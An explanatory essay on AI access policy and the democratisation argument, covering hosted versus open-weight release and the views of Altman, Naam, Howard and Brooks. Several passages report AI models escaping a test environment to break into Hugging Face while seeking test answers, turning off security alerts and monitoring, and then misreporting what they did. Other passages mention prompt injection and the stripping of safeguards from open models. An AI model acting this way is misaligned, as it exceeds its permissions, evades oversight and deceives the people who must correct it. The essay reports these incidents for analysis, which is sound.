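# Should AI be made widely available even if some harm follows? The democratisation argument and its critics

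## What access, harm and democratisation mean here

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who may use each new model and how soon. For example, millions of programmers could use a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software to repair their own code, but a few attackers could use it to break into other people's.

Supporters of the democratisation argument want powerful AI to reach as many people as possible, and they think society should accept some harm in exchange. They are more worried about concentration of power, in which a few companies, governments or people control advanced AI and what it makes possible. Many people who work on AI safety reply that some harms are too large or too permanent to accept, and that being allowed to use an AI system does not give a person any say over it. Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides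 use the words "access", "harm" and "democratisation" loosely.

### From internal use to open weights

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When someone types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it can run the model or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

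A developer can keep the file containing a model's weights and let people send the model questions, or give the file away. Four options cover most of what developers do. With the "hosted" option, people use the model through the developer's app or programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines the developer controls.

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Can the developer take it back? |
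|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that the developer has checked | The developer | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Hosted access for all | Anyone with an account | The developer | Yes, though users keep whatever answers they already have |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with a company willing to run it for them | Nobody sees more than their own copies | No |

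Real releases don't fit neatly into four rows. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three choices: which groups get it, what they may do, and which parts of the model they may do it with. It also warns against treating access as one smooth scale, because a step towards openness may matter a lot for one purpose and hardly at all for another.

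Internal use leaves all the monitoring to the company, even though it looks like the safest form of access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, includes work on infrastructure that would inform outside authorities of large internal deployments. Its inclusion as a research priority suggests that authorities can't already see these deployments.

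Vetted access usually gives approved users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Vetting would do little if the developer did not also host the model, because users who had the weights could share them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others whom it approved case by case. The weights leaked a week later and ended up on a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

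A developer that hosts its model can try to prevent harmful use with refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. The news summary *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens questions to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. Because the developer controls access, a hosted model can also become unavailable to everyone, including legitimate users such as hospitals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for several weeks in 2026 because of US export controls.

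A developer that hosts its model still can't see or prevent everything done with it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its safeguards, and that providers know little about what their customers build. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

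Open weights differ from everything above them in the table because release is permanent, and on this the two sides agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a sceptic of open weights at the frontier, has argued that nobody can revoke or update weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An open letter in favour of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a dangerous model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers. A determined person will find another copy. The developer can publish a repaired version too, but cannot make anyone install it. (Open weights are also not quite "open source", since most developers who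 publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

"Anyone" needs qualifying for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The largest of these take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the people who repurpose them for harm to be mostly well-resourced. This is somewhat reassuring at release but less so later, because hardware gets cheaper and the released file remains available.

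The choice among these options affects when people get access as well as who gets it, both of which are part of the opening question. A developer can move from a more restricted option to open weights but cannot move back. Z.AI followed the order of the table when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let security partners it had vetted try the model, then offered hosted access, and finally published the weights. Other developers change their approach from one model to the next. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020 and published weights again with gpt-oss in 2025, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) notes. Of the 96 models RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

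### Misuse, accident and slow social harm

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with AI. A fraudster who imitates the voice of somebody's daughter to ask for money is misusing a voice model. The tools for such misuse are often free, easy to use and anonymous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

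An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Most accidents are small, such as the system that told bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that did not exist, but some are larger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one newly released and one an internal prototype, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

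Loss of control is the most extreme kind of accident, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to be met. The system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be in a setting where people have given it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

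Slow social harm builds up without an attacker or a breakdown, and it can do so even when every user is satisfied and every answer is correct. People who rely on AI tools may get worse at thinking critically and start trusting the tools when they should not. *AI Safety Report 2026* by heise online relays this worry from the same international report, with the caution that the findings are early. In the extreme case, which the international report calls passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

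A case can fit more than one of these categories. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent, a system that acts on its user's behalf, reads them and follows them against the user's interests. This is misuse by the attacker, but it looks like an accident to the user.

These harms are worth separating because wider access affects each one differently. The link with misuse is direct. If, for illustration, one person in a million would use a model to do serious damage, a thousand vetted users will almost certainly include no such person, even if the vetting is worthless, while a billion users will include about a thousand. How much damage those people do depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it.

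Open weights also lower the skill an attacker needs, because not every attacker has to defeat the safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The least skilled attacker then only needs to know how to download a file.

Accidents are harder to reason about. Everyday errors grow roughly in proportion to use, but the Hugging Face breach involved a prototype that the public could not use, so restricting public access would not have prevented that model's part in it. Because access was restricted, OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype and withdraw it from its own researchers. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have done this only to its own copy. Limiting access seems to matter more here for correcting accidents than for preventing them.

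Open weights also create accident risks. People who fine-tune a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without noticing. When many products use the same few open models, one flaw can appear in all of them at once, and there is no central way to distribute a fix. But more outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws early, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nothing guarantees they will.

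Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse because they say there is "no substantial evidence" for including it. They promise to add it if evidence appears. One reason to treat this judgement with some care is that releasing open weights is the business of one of the two organisations behind it. A better reason is that loss of control, in the full sense, would be a new kind of event, so we would expect roughly this lack of evidence whether or not release makes it worse.

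### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The word "democratisation" suggests that wide access and popular control go together. Seger and colleagues analysed the term after noticing that AI companies used it for quite different aims, and they identified four.

- **Use.** More people can use AI systems, because the systems are cheap, simple and available. People spoke of "democratising" 3D printers in this sense in the early 2010s.
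- **Development.** More people can help to design, adapt and test AI systems. Publishing weights is one way to bring this about, and so are grants of computing time, training courses and tools for people who cannot program.
- **Profits.** The money that AI companies earn spreads beyond their owners, through taxes, say, or through a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold.
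- **Governance.** The people whom AI affects have influence over decisions about it, including the decision of who gets access.

These aims often support one another, but they can conflict. A drug-discovery model is useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to design poisons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few designated users might run such a model in a controlled setting while its benefits are shared widely, with the resulting medicines going to everyone who needs them.

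The conflict between democratising development and democratising governance is sharper. If most of the public wants a certain kind of model restricted, respecting that wish means fewer people can build on it, while publishing it anyway means the publisher overrules the majority. Stability AI made its image generator Stable Diffusion free to download and modify. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended the policy by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". His argument supports spreading control of the technology but, as Seger and colleagues observe, it leaves open who should make such a high-stakes decision, and here an unelected company made it.

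*Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods* (Seger et al., 2023) concludes that democratising the governance of AI comes before democratising its use, development or profits. It considers wide access democratic when the people affected would choose it through a fair process. Those people may also choose restrictions, as they do for some medicines and for nuclear weapons. The paper recommends the term "broad accessibility" for anyone who only means "available to everyone". *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024) adds that an open release can itself conflict with democratic governance when it ignores the interests of the people it affects.

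This seems right about what the word means, but it is harder to apply, because a file that anyone on Earth can download affects everyone on Earth. Seger and colleagues admit that existing democratic institutions don't extend beyond democratic societies, and that open consultations attract self-selected participants. They are more hopeful about assemblies of people chosen by lot, which Meta has tried on a nearly global scale for some of its own policy questions. No such assembly decides who gets a frontier model. For now, companies and governments are in practice the ones who decide to restrict access "on the public's behalf", even though the democratisation argument aims to limit their power.

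### Four positions that people combine

The general democratisation argument is that powerful AI should be in many hands, by whatever route, and that some harm is acceptable to prevent concentrated control. Supporters of open weights want developers to publish models for anyone to inspect, change and run, and many of them expect this to make AI safer as well as more widely shared. Others would hold back stronger systems until developers can show that they are safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty to halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. A fourth group would widen access in stages, starting with a few users and adding more as evidence of safety comes in. This position often goes with iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively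 stronger models so that developers and society learn from use at each step.

Few people fit under one label. OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights and also endorsed another from the same month in favour of having the means to slow down AI development if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the endorsement. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, yet the programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A person can consistently support wide access to today's models and be cautious about how fast much stronger ones should arrive.

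## The case for accepting some harm to keep power spread out

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, holds roughly that combination of views, and he has put the democratisation argument more bluntly than most of its supporters. On 19 February 2026 he told an AI summit in New Delhi that the futures AI companies describe come down to "unilateral control or decentralized power". He conceded that some things will go wrong when many people share control, but he thought this worth accepting for the sake of "not having one thing go mega wrong", by which he meant totalitarian control that nobody can undo. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he also mentions people who want "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", and says we should refuse that trade.

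At a press briefing the same day, Altman said he wanted AI tools in people's hands "even if it comes with some downsides", according to a Press Trust of India report published by Rediff as *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. He said people would do things with the technology that OpenAI "might not like". OpenAI could still start conservatively, he said, but giving one company or country all the power over AI, even in the name of safety, would be "disastrously bad".

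By October 2026 the argument had shifted a little. In New Delhi, the reason given for accepting harm was to avoid tyranny. Now Altman also gave the technology's benefits as a reason, telling POLITICO that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for them (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). The two claims need different evidence. Someone who thinks an AI tyranny is unlikely might still accept some harm for the sake of better medicine. Altman also said the world should not accept "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*.

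### The argument step by step

Altman did not lay out his reasoning as a list of premises. Written out in full, the New Delhi version runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Restricting access leaves that power in few hands.
3. Power in so few hands tends to lead to abuse, and the abuse lasts.
4. The harms of wide access are scattered, so society can survive them and repair the damage.
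5. It is worth putting up with many repairable harms to avoid one lasting one.

The conclusion is that wide access beats restriction even after we count the harms.

All the premises except the last are factual claims, mostly about the future, that evidence could in principle settle. The last is a value judgement. We can't determine by experiment how much fraud is worth accepting for a lower chance of tyranny, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam, for example, never agreed to take that risk to make dictatorship less likely.

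People on both sides tend to accept that AI will confer great power. Altman said in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them, though he added that OpenAI might be wrong. Dickens (2026), who wants a pause in frontier development, has a similar worry in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*. The most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could change that. *AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay, argues instead that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and predicts that people and organisations will stay in control. A reader persuaded by that essay has less reason to fear both concentrated control of AI and the extreme accidents that make others want restrictions.

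Restricting access to AI would not necessarily concentrate power in a few hands. Several rival companies can each restrict their models without any one of them gaining control of the field, and a halt to development would leave nobody in control of the strongest systems for as long as it lasted. The danger may also come more from governments than from companies. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written under a pseudonym, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on gut estimates, so it is only a rough guide. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes through a company leader alone come to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. If that is right, the case for wide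 access depends heavily on whether it gives citizens any power over their rulers.

Altman appealed to "all my study of history" to support the claim that concentrated power leads to lasting abuse, but he named no cases in the reported remarks. There are many cases of abuse but fewer of abuse that proved permanent, since most of the twentieth century's dictatorships ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of soldiers and officials. To last forever, a dictatorship would have to avoid all those endings, perhaps by using AI to do the work of the soldiers and officials. This could happen, but like many predictions about runaway AI, it is a forecast about something AI has not yet done.

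The argument depends mostly on the claim that society can survive and repair the harms of wide access. This seems right for fraud. It is much less clear for engineered diseases, a risk Altman raised in New Delhi. He expects capable biology models to be openly available and to help people create new pathogens, and he wants society to prepare a defence. Dickens adds that the spread of powerful AI increases catastrophic risks from competition. If wide access carries its own chance of a permanent disaster, then both options risk permanent harm. If, for illustration, restriction brought a 5% chance of endless tyranny and wide access a 5% chance of a pandemic from which civilisation never recovered, the frauds and break-ins would count against wide access, and only the ordinary benefits of AI would offset them.

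Altman's October version avoids this problem by excluding catastrophes. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said that society should accept limited and understandable harms, but that a catastrophe must not happen even once. This makes the argument much easier to accept but also much narrower, because it now applies only to harms that somebody has judged in advance to be limited. It leaves open who makes that judgement and how sure they have to be. Any release of a powerful model carries some chance of catastrophe, however small, so the rule has to mean keeping that chance below some level, which Altman has not specified.

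### Freedom, many minds and two analogies

Altman has other reasons for wide access that don't depend on fear of a tyrant, including freedom. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that people differ in what they need, so OpenAI wants to allow its users as much autonomy "as we reasonably can". Adults decide for themselves whether to climb mountains, and they could reasonably expect the same freedom with software. The comparison works best when the risk falls on the user, so it is weaker for a tool that finds security holes, which might be used to break into the systems of people who had no part in the decision.

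Altman is also counting on a very large number of people to find good uses that no company would think of. His essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) describes "a great deal of talent right now without the resources to fully express itself". He imagines that by 2035 anyone could call on the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025. This is a serious consideration, since a company that picks the users in advance has to guess where the good ideas will come from. But it is at least as good a reason to give people more of the AI we already know to be fairly safe as it is to give them the newest model early.

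Both ideas appear in the electricity analogy that opens *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that Altman published in June 2026 with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They describe power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electricity first brought light after dark and less hauling of water, and later, as more people could use it, led to machines, computers and better medicine. They credit electrification and related advances with a good part of the roughly 23-year rise in average lifespan by the end of the century. That figure also reflects sanitation and healthcare, so it doesn't show how much access to electricity contributed.

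The analogy supports wide use quite well but hardly supports spreading power. Electricity improved the lives of the families in that town, but they did not run the generating station, and in many places a single utility supplied everyone, so control stayed concentrated. If AI follows the same course, people could get most of the benefits that Altman and Pachocki describe and still face the danger Altman warned about in New Delhi.

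In a footnote, Altman and Pachocki use cars to explain what they mean by resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Cars became broadly beneficial, they write, because societies developed seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads rather than trying to stop people from driving.

Much of this came late. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and US federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, when crashes were killing around 50,000 Americans a year. Society could survive learning this slowly because each crash killed a few people at most and no single crash could end driving. Engineers also learned what to fix by studying wrecked cars. AI-assisted fraud is similar in these respects. Victims report it, banks adapt, and the next version of the trick works somewhat less well.

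Unlike a car crash, a new pathogen would spread far beyond the person who released it, and a defence that arrived 60 years later would be useless. *Our principles* seems to recognise this, because it calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, which people would need to have ready beforehand. The history of the car is therefore a reasonable guide to small, separate harms but a poor guide to harms that can spread on their own.

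The car comparison is also too pessimistic in one way. A developer can change a hosted model for every user overnight, while cars without seat belts stayed on the road for years after 1968. Open-weight models are more like the old cars. Societies also eventually required drivers to have a licence, which is a form of vetting, so the history of the car supports the case for checks on users as well as the case for giving everyone the technology.

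### Ramez Naam's plural AI

The argument also has supporters who don't run an AI company. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, clean-energy investor and science fiction author, calls his version "plural AI". Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three. His father discovered how much the Egyptian government had lied only after he read uncensored books in America. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) suggests that people with such a background often fear concentrated power much more than power that is spread out.

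Naam's July 2026 essay *Two AI futures to choose from* compares two ways powerful AI might turn out safe. In the "Singleton" world, one system vastly stronger than any other keeps everyone safe, because the people who built it were trustworthy and happened to get there first. In the "Plural" world, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from many people and systems checking one another. Naam expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects in the plural world. He points out that the printing press, the internet and mobile phones brought those too, but each has improved life overall.

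Altman has moved towards the same view. He told a podcast in October that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one with an IQ of a trillion (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He reasoned that society is robust because many people keep each other in check.

Naam goes further than Altman on the burden of proof. He would favor the plural world unless there is extremely strong evidence against it, because he thinks the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He overstates the contrast. No past tyranny ran on advanced AI, so his own fear requires some extrapolation. There is also now some evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, including the breach of Hugging Face, though these incidents fall far short of extinction. Huxiu's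 *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that two of its models had wrongly turned off security alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then given answers that did not match what they had done. OpenAI had no good explanation at the time.

Naam also argues that the AI industry has no natural tendency towards monopoly, because models lack the network effects that kept people on one operating system and users can switch between them at almost no cost. He considers several competing companies with closed models "substantially better" than one laboratory, and thinks open weights add further protection. If he is right, heavy regulation might create a monopoly that the market would not, which is why he calls the proposed solutions "a risk factor for totalitarianism". But his argument also weakens the case for accepting harm. A world with several competing developers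 and strict safeguards already avoids the Singleton, so fear of a Singleton is little reason to loosen the safeguards.

A reader commenting under the July essay objects more simply that variety isn't good in itself, and that nobody would want "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Naam has said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". The words "by itself" exclude the case where wide access looks most dangerous, in which a person uses a model to make a pathogen.

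### The limits OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's written position is more cautious than Naam's. In *Our principles*, OpenAI accepts a duty to minimise harm, including local harm, and promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", with looser constraints as evidence comes in. This nearly reverses Naam's burden of proof, because Naam would release a new model when there is little evidence either way, while OpenAI would keep some constraints on it. On this point Altman is closer to those who would widen access in stages than to the most committed supporters of plural AI.

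*Our principles* also allows for times when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". It doesn't describe what would make this necessary, but there have been some examples. Altman said in October that OpenAI had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed an internal test of alignment (whether it reliably does what people intend).

The largest exception is an international body that OpenAI proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how the developer deployed the result. Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi. *Built for broad benefit* adds that such a body should let the world slow frontier development "when needed" so that safety work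 can keep pace.

In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents. It also wants the US government to evaluate the most capable models and a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Altman told POLITICO that he would exempt models a generation or two behind the frontier from licensing, even if some bad things followed. This makes sense if society adapts to each generation of models before the next arrives. The case is weaker for dangers that depend on what a model can do, because a model that can help make a pathogen can still do so after a better one comes out.

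On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They present human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and they propose that all leading developers prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

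These exceptions fit uneasily with the argument, because a body that can stop anyone from training a powerful model holds a great deal of power itself, even if it answers to many countries. Altman seems to regard it as the least bad option. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported that he told staff in October about three ways to develop AI safely. According to Huxiu, these were a body like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, and one company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. He preferred the international body and rejected the dominant company. He also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime.

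### From the 2018 Charter to "Our principles"

OpenAI has talked about sharing AI from the start, but what it wants to share has changed. Fortune (2026) found that in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI promised to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI again promised broad benefits and also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It was also very worried about a race that left no time for safety. If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and help it. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety concerns grew.

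*Three Observations*, in February 2025, shifted the emphasis towards individual empowerment. Altman wrote that empowerment has to be balanced with safety, but that OpenAI should lean towards empowerment as AI advances, perhaps with more open-source releases. The other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. *Our principles*, in April 2026, listed democratisation first, meaning both access for everyone and democratic decisions about AI. Altman also called OpenAI's nervousness over releasing GPT-2 a "misplaced worry", though it led the company to iterative deployment.

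*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that OpenAI has dropped its promise to stop competing and stand aside. OpenAI now expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going on. The company may well have dropped the promise because it now has much more to lose. It may also have come to fear that the promise would put the most powerful AI in the hands of a single project. Altman wrote in the same month that advanced AI has a "ring of power" quality which "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

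OpenAI sells access to AI, so it is natural to suspect that the argument serves its business. When *Three Observations* came out, the company was trying to restructure as a for-profit and hoped for $100 billion in annual revenue by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its early filings had described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Our principles* attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, but a company that only wanted to win the market might buy just as much.

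A commercial motive does not make an argument false. If it did, we would have to reject both the case for wide access and the case for restriction whenever a company made them. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, makes the same charge against the other side, accusing a handful of AI companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. Naam, who has no frontier model to sell, reaches much the same conclusion as Altman.

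A company's motive is still a good reason to check claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust, such as how well its safeguards work. It may also help explain which conclusions the company acts on. If the danger is that a few organisations control advanced AI, OpenAI is one of them, and selling hosted access to a billion people leaves it able to watch, change or withdraw what they use. OpenAI has published the weights of some models but keeps its strongest ones to itself. There may be good safety reasons for this, but in New Delhi Altman called such reasons dangerous when they leave all the power with one company. On the other hand, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost".

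## The case for open weights

Altman accepts some harm as a consequence of keeping power spread out. Many supporters of open weights deny this trade-off, arguing that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer because outsiders can look for the model's flaws and defenders can run it on their own machines. If they are right, there is much less need to decide how much harm to accept in return for wide access.

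The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights before the end of the month. K3 came close to the best American models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the best open-weight models now trailed the best closed ones by perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. Within days the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that the letter never mentions China.

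### The letter's arguments

The letter, which Microsoft hosts on its website, begins with the argument that open models widen access, since a university or a small company can download one and build on it without paying to train its own. The signatories suggest keeping expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. Many people already seem to work this way. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*.

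A model that is free to download still costs money to run. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the analyst Ben Thompson compares Moonshot's K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that K3 generates, half OpenAI's price. But K3 reportedly uses many more tokens to finish the same task, which could cancel the saving.

The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition. When many companies can host and adapt the same model, they have to compete on price, and so do the sellers of chips and applications. This seems right about prices, but it is less clear that open weights spread power, because only a few organisations can afford to train the next model.

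The argument about ownership is stronger. An organisation that holds the weights can keep its data on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. This helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' logs because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the security team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. However, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation can reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing new versions. It can keep and fine-tune the model it has, but it may lack the training data and methods to rebuild it, and so fall behind.

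The main safety argument for open weights is that outside researchers can study a model's internal workings and modify it without asking the developer. With a closed model, they can do only the research that the company allows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier.

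Finally, the signatories describe closed models as single points of failure. Open weights do prevent an outage from cutting off every user at once, but many products built on the same open model can still share a hidden flaw. Avoiding that requires many independently trained models, open or closed.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Tse and colleagues add that a developer cannot connect a harmful incident to whoever caused it, and that users can remove the watermarks that identify text or images as AI-made. The signatories reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They give no evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers, and Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers would gain more.

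### Who signed, and what they sell

None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and several investment firms, and the model developers among them, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported a longer list of 32 the same day, which included OpenAI. Google joined over the weekend. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft's list includes Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic or Apple.

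Most of these companies stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and it may need other customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic look for alternatives to its chips. Replit builds a programming service on other companies' models and would like those models to be cheaper. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

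OpenAI's and Google's support for the letter is harder to explain, because free models compete with what they sell. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may mainly want to stop the government from deciding which models companies can offer. The letter was also easy to sign, because the signatories ask the government to fund computing power and shared training data and to avoid "premature restrictions", but don't promise to publish anything themselves. Axios observes that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open weights. That fits Nvidia well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic, which has much the same business, did not.

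### Howard's "haves" and "have-nots"

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had made a fuller case three years earlier. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model and could fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Anyone else who wanted that power would try to steal the weights, bribe an employee or spend about $100 million training their own model. Howard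 expects this to divide the world into "haves", including large companies, governments and organised criminals, and "have-nots" with no comparable means of defending themselves.

Howard disagrees with Altman here. By Howard's standard, a billion people with ChatGPT accounts are still have-nots, because OpenAI decides what they can do with the model.

He also considers the possibility that AI never becomes so powerful. Licensing would then be unnecessary and somewhat bad for competition, but "we can live with that". So he thinks licensing could be disastrous if AI becomes very powerful and would do little good otherwise. This overlooks the possibility of a model strong enough to help a few people do enormous damage, but not strong enough to make its owners more powerful than a state. Keeping the weights of such a model private could prevent the damage without creating a tyranny.

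Howard would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and secure sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA, rather than license development. He argues that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face break-in poses a problem for this view because it happened during OpenAI's own testing, where a rule about medical or financial applications would not have applied. But it supports his suspicion that companies with closed models are less in control than advocates of licensing assume.

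### Brooks on digital feudalism

Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, is more willing to admit that openness has drawbacks. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, he accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one. But he objects that companies had settled on publishing weaker models while keeping the best ones closed. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which came out two days later.

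If this continues, Brooks expects a "digital feudalism" in which workers and public agencies depend on AI but have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". A hospital, for example, could not check a rented model for hidden faults before using it, or adapt it freely to local needs. It would also have to trust the company to keep patient records private.

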